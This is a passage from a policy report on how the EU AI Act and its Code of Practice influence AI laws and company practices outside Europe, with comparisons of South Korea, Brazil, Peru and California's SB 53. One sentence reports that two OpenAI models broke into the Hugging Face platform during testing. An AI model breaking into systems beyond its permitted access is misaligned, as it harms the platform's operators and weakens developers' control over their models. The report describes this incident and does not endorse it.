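| Peru | 2023 law with binding 2025 regulation | Banned, high-risk and acceptable | Developers and organisations using AI | No separate AI fines | From January 2026, in stages by sector |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate only | Excessive (banned), high and other | Developers, distributors and organisations using AI | 2% of turnover in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation | None |
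| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | High-impact | Those who design, supply or manage AI systems | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | None |

South Korea's law is the best-known one that resembles the AI Act, but it left out the Act's most demanding parts. It bans no uses of AI outright. The Act requires a provider to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it. In South Korea, companies can choose whether to seek outside certification, as Anda Bologa wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Korean officials mostly act after a system is on the market. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million for breaking one of the EU's bans, more than 30,000 times the Korean maximum. South Korea also combined its rules with tax breaks and research money for its AI companies.

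Vietnam stayed closer to the EU's method by requiring developers to have high-risk systems assessed before use. Kazakhstan kept a list of banned practices. Its law took effect on 18 January 2026, four days before South Korea's, although the press widely described the Korean law as the world's second after the EU's. Japan's law, passed in 2025, mainly promotes AI and contains no risk categories or fines.

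Canada and Peru acted before the EU finished its Act, so they could draw only on its drafts. The Canadian government introduced a bill in June 2022, but it lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Peru's Congress passed its law in July 2023, and the government later filled in the details with a regulation that follows the European categories more closely. Analysts cited by CEPA have warned that Peru lacks the means to enforce its rules.

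Bologa gives several reasons why few countries have copied the Act. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo thinks it is too confusing to copy because it combines product safety checks, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, also legal scholars, think the EU acted too far ahead of international work at the G7 and the OECD. Governments also tend to expect more benefit than harm from AI, and the Act makes companies pay for compliance before they have sold anything. Britain, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand have mainly used guidance and existing laws instead. Switzerland plans narrow changes to its laws. Norway is writing the Act into its own law, but it adopts most EU market rules under a treaty, so its decision is weak evidence of the Act's appeal.

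These results look less disappointing when compared with the early spread of privacy law. Sweden passed its privacy law in 1973, and only a handful of countries had followed by 1980. Four of the seven countries in the table brought binding rules into force within two years of the AI Act's publication. The spread of European privacy law also depended on later events, above all the 1995 directive's restrictions on sending data abroad, and the EU could still create a similar incentive for AI.

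### How much of the law on general-purpose AI is binding

Counting AI laws shows little about what they require. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined individual provisions instead. They looked only at rules that reach general-purpose AI (GPAI). They chose 19 countries and the EU, none of which, by their definition, is home to a company training the most advanced models. They proceeded as follows:

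1. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each place for laws, guidance, strategies and bills.
2. They kept a document only if it defined GPAI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to such models. This left 101 documents.
3. They extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions.
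4. They recorded whether each provision was binding, on whom it placed a duty, and what followed if someone ignored it. Where a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too, 205 times in all.
5. Outside experts checked the results for each place. For most records an AI model had proposed the coding, and a researcher checked each entry against the original text.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of them and Brazil 18, while about half of the places studied had none of their own. Brazil's 18 come from criminal law and from rules that its judicial and electoral authorities wrote for their own fields, not from its AI bill. One of these rules requires courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours.

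Governments seldom required testing, though they often wrote about it. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing and checking. Six were binding, and only four of those required anyone to carry out a test. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Most specified a type of test but not the result needed to pass. None of the countries had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose AI models by name.

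According to the paper's abstract, no law outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. The main text, however, counts Article 30 of South Korea's law as a binding testing duty that reaches developers. That article only asks companies offering high-impact AI to make an effort to have it verified or certified beforehand, with no fine if they don't, so the abstract's claim is right in substance. Outside the EU, model providers also have no binding duty to report serious incidents.

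The 22% figure is a share of provisions, so a country that publishes a lot of guidance lowers it without weakening any law. The study left out rules on AI in general, which is why Japan has no binding provisions in it despite its 2025 law, and it did not cover Vietnam or Kazakhstan. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU was likely to do well because the four subjects came partly from the AI Act.

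A rule's written form also doesn't always show how much force it has. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it. The United Arab Emirates' central bank can issue guidance on AI that banks treat as law, because they could lose their licences if they ignore it. A country can therefore follow a standard in practice without copying it into a statute.

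### The EU postpones its own rules

The EU's main rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the date before then. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments on 19 November 2025, and legislators separated the part on AI so that they could pass it in time. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

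The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
- Rules for AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late and some member states had not appointed regulators. The amendments also eased requirements for smaller companies, took machinery out of the full high-risk rules, and replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning.

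The same regulation also tightened parts of the Act. It banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or fake sexual images of identifiable people, and gave more power to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI. Most transparency duties and the AI Office's power to enforce the GPAI rules took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. Providers of systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output as AI-generated.

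South Korea kept to its schedule after the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's high-risk rules, which suggests it wasn't following the EU closely. Its law took effect two months after the proposal, so Korean duties for high-impact AI began nearly two years before the EU's for stand-alone high-risk systems. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law three weeks after the proposal. The law's extra time for existing systems resembles the EU's staged timetable, but most large regulatory laws include something similar.

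South Korea has enforced its law lightly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised the country for putting guidance ahead of penalties in the first year (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells AI services in South Korea, so it has an interest in light enforcement. In November, a Korean lawyer said that it was still unclear which companies had which duties, and that people harmed by an AI system's own actions had too few ways to obtain compensation (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

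Korean legislators have proposed both tightening and loosening the country's AI Basic Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage dangerous models, another would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do, and a third would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from the duty to label AI-made content. When the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI in August, people in the Korean industry expected little extra effect in Korea, according to 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

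Brazil did slow down, but the reported reasons were domestic. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies said the bill could advance only after talks with the Senate. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that deputies had put off the vote until after the autumn elections. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that the Chamber had 37 related proposals attached to the bill by 1 October. The EU's delay may have made it easier to wait, but deputies had already taken a year and a half over the bill.

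Chile's bill has also stalled. Experts consulted by Schwab and colleagues described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the AI Act. Universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The AI Act's difficulties may have helped the bill's opponents, but the change of government is a more obvious explanation for the delay. So far there is little evidence that the EU's new dates led other governments to change theirs.

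### Do EU-style rules hold back poorer countries?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that often criticises EU digital rules, argues that copying them harms poorer countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". Its main arguments are that poorer countries copy the rules under economic pressure and had no say in them, that their regulators and companies cannot afford the rules, and that the EU rarely gives them the promised reward.

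The argument about rewards is the best supported. When ITIF wrote, the EU had recognised 16 places as having adequate data protection, and only Argentina and Uruguay were in the Global South. Kenya had modelled its 2019 data protection law on the GDPR with EU support but had no adequacy decision. Brazil received one in January 2026, more than five years after its GDPR-style law took effect, so the reward sometimes comes, but slowly. A government that copies the AI Act can't expect even a delayed reward of this kind.

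The evidence on costs is weaker. ITIF cites a study that attributed a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output and a 7.8% fall in Indonesia's between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data. But the main duties in South Africa's privacy law began only in 2020, and Indonesia passed its general privacy law in 2022. The figures may be evidence that restricting data is expensive, but they don't measure the cost of GDPR-style laws that were not yet in force. ITIF also blames the GDPR for encouraging rules that keep data inside a country. The GDPR limits transfers abroad but doesn't require companies to store data in the EU, though some governments that borrowed from it added local storage requirements.

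ITIF's point about capacity is more persuasive, because a regulator with few staff would struggle to judge the risk assessments that the AI Act requires. A company that already complies in Europe can reuse much of its paperwork, but a local start-up has to write its own from scratch. Copying the whole Act could therefore favour the foreign companies that a government most wants to supervise.

Nobody has answered ITIF point by point, but other researchers reach a different conclusion from similar complaints. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, agree that European rules often fit poorly with other countries' societies and economies. They see the main problem as exclusion, with rich countries and large companies writing standards that the rest of the world has to live with. They want the excluded countries to write more of their own rules and have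 a bigger say in international ones, and they don't treat lighter regulation as a goal.

The African Union's AI strategy, which its executive council endorsed in July 2024, groups risks differently from the AI Act. The Act sorts systems by how they are used, while the strategy names four kinds of risk: to the environment, from systems themselves (such as bias), to social structures (such as jobs and equality), and to African values. It addresses electronic waste and the water that data centres use because mining and oil companies have badly polluted parts of the continent. But the strategy isn't binding, so its adoption is not a test of whether a home-grown approach would be cheaper to enforce.

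Some lawmakers in poorer countries also seem to want strict rules. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties for AI providers outside the EU, while countries with larger AI industries often preferred voluntary approaches. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that poorer countries need light rules, because EU influence may explain part of the strictness and none of the four countries had passed its bill by the end of July 2026. Local preferences are also hard to infer from a copied text. Boshe and Goberna Caride note that the African Union's own data treaty requires members to respect the rights of local communities as well as individuals, but African privacy laws don't include this requirement.

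The dispute is partly about which parts of the Act to copy. A poor country could adopt a short list of banned uses and a labelling rule, which are fairly cheap to check, and leave out the risk files. ITIF's cost argument is much weaker against a law like that.

### Has American pressure overtaken the EU's example?

Some analysts think the United States now influences other countries' AI rules more than the EU does. CEPA raised the idea of a "Washington effect" in 2025, when European leaders were debating whether to pause the AI Act. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI safety order and told agencies to avoid rules that might impede innovation. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, and several European governments said the timetable was unrealistic. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks the EU could once regulate foreign technology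 companies because few people outside the industry paid attention, and that enforcing the Act against leading American developers is now politically fragile.

The dates weaken part of this argument. South Korea's National Assembly passed its law, with its tiny fines, on 26 December 2024. Brazil's Senate had already softened some of its high-risk rules, and Brazilian industry had pushed for lighter rules well before there was any new American policy to follow. Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before Trump took office. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru adopted binding rules in late 2025, when American opposition to AI regulation was well known.

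American influence on the EU itself is more plausible, since the United States has pressed it to reduce trade barriers created by its rules. But even without that pressure, the high-risk rules would have been hard to apply on time because standards and regulators were missing. The regulation that postponed parts of the Act also tightened others, which is hard to explain if the EU was mainly giving way to American demands.

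Pressure and example are also separate questions. If a government dropped or weakened an AI law in return for lower tariffs, as some have accepted American car standards, that would be strong evidence of pressure. Even without a bargain, opponents of regulation can point out that the country with the leading AI companies has no comprehensive national AI law. This example may well have discouraged some governments, but there is little evidence of it, because when nobody introduces a bill, there is no text to compare with other laws.

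### How to recognise a copy

Two governments with similar AI laws may both have copied a third source. For example, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both base their definitions of AI on the OECD's, so a country with much the same wording may have taken it from any of the three.

Greenleaf's method for privacy law also works for AI law. The AI Act bans particular uses, requires checks before sale and sets a computing threshold for models. The OECD's principles include none of these, so they are better evidence of European influence than words such as "risk" and "transparency". Brazil's bill and Kazakhstan's law also ban some uses outright, and Vietnam's law requires checks before use. South Korea's law has a computing threshold, while Japan's has none of the three features.

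South Korea seems to have combined a European kind of rule with an American number. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations of computing to train it. South Korea's government set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and added two conditions about how advanced and how dangerous the model is. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10²⁶ for its reporting requirement, and California's 2025 law on advanced models uses the same number. South Korea may, however, simply have chosen a round figure that few existing models would reach.

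Countries can also copy EU rules indirectly, as Brazil did with the fines in its AI bill. The bill has the same maximum fine as Brazil's existing 2018 data protection law, 2% of turnover in Brazil up to R$50 million. That law had followed the GDPR in linking fines to turnover.

The timing of a law helps show whether it copied the AI Act only if the comparison starts from the Act's draft. Peru's 2023 law came before the final Act but two years after the Commission published its draft. A rule that looks European may also come from a country's own earlier laws. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions were most common in areas such as child protection and manipulation, where existing law already banned the conduct. About four in five of the institutions responsible for general-purpose AI existed before they took on that role. Many governments were extending their own laws to a new technology,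 and would probably have banned AI-made images of child abuse even if the EU had not acted.

The strongest evidence that a country copied the Act is a statement by its drafters, as in Mauritius and Nigeria, or a detail that makes sense only in the original. A law that refers to a body existing only in the EU, or keeps an exception meant for EU member states, almost certainly contains copied text. Researchers could also compare successive drafts of the same bill. If a country changed its draft soon after the EU changed its own, and in the same unusual way, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Researchers could try this with the EU's 2026 amendments, because the new ban on fake sexual images and the narrower definition of a safety component have precise wording they can look for in later bills.

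## Do AI companies apply EU requirements outside the EU?

Most countries without an AI law like the EU's still use AI models from companies that have to obey it. Those companies seem to apply some EU requirements everywhere and others only in Europe. A developer usually sells the same model in Kenya or Brazil that it tested and made safer for the European market, but it need not share the reports it writes for EU regulators with anyone else. It is hard to show that the EU caused the safety work, because leading developers were already doing some of it before the EU's rules applied.

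### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung went through the draft AI Act and asked which duties companies would follow worldwide. Their reasoning resembles the earlier comparison of strict and lax versions, with customers' preferences and other countries' rules added. A company that already sells a compliant product in the EU will sell the same product elsewhere if:

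L + V < D + F

L is the revenue the company loses because some foreign customers prefer the laxer product. It can be negative, because some customers may prefer a compliant product. V is the extra cost of running the compliant product for foreign customers. D is the cost of building and maintaining a second product, and F is the cost of making that second product meet other countries' rules.

Maintaining a separate EU version of a product is expensive when the two versions split early in development, for example when a rule about training data forces a company to train a second model. The cost can also be very small. Tesla met European driver-assistance rules by limiting Autopilot in Europe through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

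Applying an EU requirement to customers outside the EU adds little cost when a company pays most of the cost once. A study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. But the cost of human oversight grows with the number of customers, because there are more decisions to oversee.

The table compares the predictions with what had happened by December 2026.

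| Duty | Would companies follow it worldwide? (2022 prediction) | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Mostly not, unless the ban on manipulation forced changes to recommendation systems | In force since February 2025, with no clear public example of a worldwide redesign |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling its output | Likely for some companies, if customers come to expect it | In force since August 2026; some companies already labelled output worldwide |
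| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Likely, because manufacturers tend to sell one version worldwide | Untested until August 2028 |
| AI for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Untested until December 2027 |
| AI for credit scoring, education and policing | Unlikely, because these products already differ by region | Untested until December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if the Act covered them and compliance meant changing how developers train them | The Act covers them; duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |
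| Liability for harm | Unclear | The EU dropped its proposal on AI liability; new general product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 |

Most of these predictions can't be checked yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* summarised a more sceptical forecast by the policy researcher Alex Engler, though he rated chatbot notices as more likely to spread than Siegmann and Anderljung did.

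The EU's labelling duties have begun, but they are a poor test of its influence. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed the EU's code on labelling AI content. OpenAI, which signed, attaches a record of origin to its files and adds the invisible SynthID watermark. These marks stay in a file wherever it goes, and marking every file is probably easier than working out which users are in Europe. But Google introduced SynthID in August 2023 and OpenAI began attaching records of origin to images in February 2024, both before the AI Act became law. China has also required labels since September 2025, eleven months before the EU did.

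General-purpose models are a better test. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung could only guess whether the Act would cover them. They also thought developers could avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding customers from using a model for high-risk purposes. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3, an early language model, already barred customers from using it to help decide who qualified for credit, jobs or housing.

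### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, but gives little detail on how. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, to fill this gap. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

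The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those above the Act's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a process that a developer repeats for each major release:

1. It identifies the risks the model could pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
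2. It tests the model for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with limits that it set in advance.
4. If a risk is above its limit, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It should release the model only when every risk is acceptable.
5. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

Each developer sets its own limits, so two companies can both follow the Code and accept different amounts of risk. Setting the limits in advance still makes it harder for a company to relax them when a release is due.

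### Can a company follow the Code only in Europe?

In an April 2026 article summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that companies can comply with AI rules one market at a time. He contrasts these rules with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data. After that, they had no economic reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. A trained AI model, he argues, can stay the same everywhere while its accompanying documents change, so a company can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum at little extra cost. He makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model itself. In that case the EU could influence practice worldwide, but only if it specified its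 requirements early enough.

Iradukunda, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme based in Nairobi, thinks the Code already has this effect. Iradukunda argues that the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures all apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. CSET made a similar argument when the Code appeared.

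The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the Code requires changes to models now, and the answer varies by measure. The examples below of what developers can do come mainly from ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

| Measure | Where the developer does the work | Could it do this only for Europe? |
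|---|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Before training the model | Only by training a second model |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | On the finished model | No, because the results hold wherever it sells that model |
| Protecting unreleased model parameters from theft | On its own computers | No |
| Naming who is responsible for risk, and giving them staff, money and computing power | Inside the company | Only with separate management for Europe |
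| Releasing the model to users in stages | In the service | Yes, cheaply |
| Writing reports on the model and on incidents | In documents for the EU's AI Office | Yes, because nobody else has to receive them |

Iradukunda is right about the first four measures, but companies can easily limit staged release and reports to Europe. They may also be able to offer a different version elsewhere without training a second model, because many safeguards come from fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a small set of examples, or from filters that check users' requests. CSET thought it unlikely that anyone would train a second model at this scale just to avoid the Act, but Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that maintaining two versions is much cheaper when they differ only after the initial training.

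Even so, developers have little reason to sell a less protected version outside Europe. They would have to test it separately, and someone in Germany could probably reach it through a foreign internet connection. They would also save little, since a safeguard against helping with biological weapons affects few paying customers. This could change if safeguards became expensive or blocked a lot of ordinary work.

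Christoph has a stronger case on documentation. The Code's transparency chapter covers models distributed within the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so a model sold only elsewhere doesn't need the documentation it requires. Companies send their detailed safety report on each advanced model to the AI Office. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed the requirement to publish summaries of these reports because it would allow public scrutiny. CSET was more critical because a company has to publish a summary only when its model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. Kenya, for example, may therefore get a safer model without its regulators having any way to confirm that it is safer.

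In *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), Christoph suggests how to change this. He imagines a developer's compliance team choosing between documents written only for Europe and documents that regulators elsewhere can also use. He wants the AI Office to require a standard summary of which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had and which methods they used, so that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could rely on the results without repeating the tests. He thinks this would appeal most to countries that import AI, because countries hoping to build their own industry may prefer to develop their own testing.

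A late adopter could require every company that files a safety report with the EU to send it a copy, without waiting for a standard format. The company would already have paid for the testing and writing, so it would have a weak case for objecting to the cost. An early regulator doesn't have this option because no reports exist yet.

### Who signed, and who checks

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to find another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign and isn't on the list. No Chinese developer is on the list either, although companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download. All these companies still have to obey the AI Act if they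 supply models in the EU. But if Iradukunda's argument depends on companies signing, it doesn't cover a Kenyan business that runs a downloaded Chinese model.

Google and Facebook applied the EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech to their services worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung attribute this partly to the small number of large companies in the market, which could all adopt the code together without any of them losing business to the others. Developers that sign the EU's AI code have less of this protection, because they compete with Meta and the Chinese companies, which have not signed it.

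The copyright chapter could in principle have more effect outside the EU than many of the safety measures. It covers how developers collect training data, which they do before they know who will use the model. If a developer leaves out a European newspaper's articles because the publisher objected, users in every country get a model trained without them.

The EU's influence on companies' practices abroad depends on whether they comply in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers also have until August 2027 to make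 models released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

A later inquiry could show more about the EU's reach. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By November, the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessment and security in response, according to *The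 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Developers test a model before they release it anywhere, so any improvement they make to testing because of these questions will help users in every country. But it may be hard to tell whether testing has improved. In an open letter, campaigners and researchers warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to verify those declarations.

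### Did the Code lead companies or follow them?

If developers would have taken the same precautions anyway, the Code hasn't changed what users elsewhere get. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compared the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies, such as safety policies and the reports that accompany new models. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it found passages that seemed relevant from at least five companies.

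That suggests the drafters were largely writing down ideas the industry already knew. It doesn't show that most companies had adopted them, because five companies are fewer than half of those reviewed and a relevant passage may only describe an intention. Stelling and colleagues say their comparison isn't a judgement on compliance.

CSET is much more critical of companies' practices in the same period and thinks the Code goes far beyond them. It cites reviews which found that almost no developer had defined how much risk was acceptable, and that fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported serious testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber attacks. The two accounts are compatible because companies had written about most of the subjects in the Code, but few had gone as far as it requires.

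The dates also suggest that companies influenced the Code. Anthropic published its first policy for managing dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. The Commission published the Code more than a year later. But the EU was negotiating the AI Act while companies were writing these policies, and some companies may have expected similar rules to become law. This exchange between companies and regulators is closer to the experimentalist governance Crum describes than to a rule that simply spreads outwards from Brussels.

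The EU regulated early, but much of the material for its rules came from the practices of American companies, which had built and sold the technology first. The Code may still have an effect worldwide by making those practices harder to drop. A company can withdraw a public promise when a competitor moves ahead, but if it has signed the Code, it would have to explain the change to the AI Office. The best way to test for this effect would be to repeat the Oxford comparison with documents from 2026 and later, focusing on the limits companies set in advance and their use of outside evaluators, where earlier practice was weakest.

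### Citing the AI Act is not the same as applying it

The broadest data on companies come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected information on how 2,973 companies around the world govern their use of AI. Hajdari's Euronews article on the findings, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU.

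Only 13% of the companies (about 386) had a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% (about 205) cited the Act, and 47% of those (about 96) were non-EU companies. Non-EU companies that cite the Act therefore make up roughly 3% of the sample. About 34 of them (35%) are American, and just over half of the American companies are in information technology. The Foundation says the effect is "not yet broad-based".

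Many of these non-EU companies are probably legally required to follow the Act, although Hajdari writes that they are not. The Act applies to companies anywhere if people in the EU use their AI systems or the systems' output, as Hajdari's own article explains. The American companies that cite the Act are mainly technology and healthcare firms with large European markets.

Citing the Act is also weak evidence of what a company does, because the company may be naming it as a business risk or following it only in its European branch. In the Foundation's data, only 12.4% of all the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI might harm employees' rights.

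Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. But a foreign company that cites the Act is probably large and has lawyers working on the subject. To show that the Act itself made the difference, researchers would need to follow the same companies over time or compare how one company treats customers inside and outside the EU.

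### How companies treated other users under the GDPR

Comparisons of that kind for privacy law have had mixed results. In a 2019 Princeton thesis cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, Jeremy Colvin found that 58% of popular websites gave American users two GDPR rights: to have their data erased and to take a copy elsewhere. No federal law required most of these sites to do so, but some may have been preparing for a California law with similar rights, which passed in 2018 and was due to apply from January 2020.

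Large technology companies differed in how far they applied the GDPR outside the EU. In May 2018, Microsoft said it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Facebook offered similar privacy controls in many countries, but it changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company. Those users lost a route to claiming rights under EU law, although the product stayed much the same.

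Facebook's decision weakens Christoph's contrast between privacy and AI, because the company separated users' legal rights by region at little cost while keeping its systems largely shared. AI companies can similarly keep a model largely the same across regions while varying its documents.

Companies' systems also changed outside Europe. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. It counted how often each site connected its visitors to outside technology companies, such as advertisers and firms that measure web traffic. Websites cut these connections substantially, including sites that the GDPR didn't bind. This is stronger evidence than a privacy policy because it records what the sites did. The data cover only the first six months under the GDPR,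 so they can't show whether the change lasted.

### California's law on advanced models

California has a different kind of leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because they all have their headquarters there. They can avoid EU rules by keeping a product out of Europe, but they can't easily move their offices and researchers out of California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

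| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Text settled | Act in 2024, Code in July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Who sees the safety framework | The AI Office; the public sees a summary in limited cases | Everyone |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

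California's SB 53 would bind a developer based in the state even if it sold little there. The California effect that David Vogel described, by contrast, depended on foreign carmakers wanting to sell to Californians. SB 53 also covers Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

The EU demands more of developers than California's SB 53 does. It expects them to hold back a model until its risks are acceptable and to use independent outside evaluators, and its fines are far larger. SB 53, the later law, relies mainly on public disclosure. It may do more to inform people outside both places, because a regulator in Brazil can read the framework a developer publishes online but not the fuller report the developer sends to Brussels.

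The EU's rules and California's law define harms differently, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, and the EU's rules have no close match for the "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" that trigger duties in California. A developer therefore has to sort the same events into two sets of categories. A late adopter that wants to reuse existing reports would have to choose one set or accept both.

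Developers that must obey both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 will probably follow whichever is stricter on each point, so their behaviour can't show which law is responsible. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are more informative, because they fall under the EU's strictest duties but below SB 53's threshold. If developers test those models as thoroughly as their largest ones and sell them with the same safeguards everywhere, EU rules are a more likely explanation than California's. The companies' own policies could still explain this behaviour, so the comparison should include Meta and others that haven't signed the Code.

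## Do lighter rules attract deployment, and do they stay light?

Some governments try to attract AI companies with lighter rules than their neighbours have. This has worked better for tests and first launches, which a company can move within days, than for full services, which have to be where the customers are. Most places that began with light rules have since added requirements, though often little more than a signed declaration.

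### What economists have found about races to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, governments keep relaxing their rules to win business from one another. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviewed research on such races in labour law, environmental protection, company law and finance. Under its two conditions for a race, firms must move across borders because regulation costs them less elsewhere, and governments must write their rules to influence those moves. The review found that both conditions hold only rarely. More often, local politics gives each place its own level of regulation, and where rules do become more alike, the usual cause is imitation or deliberate agreement.

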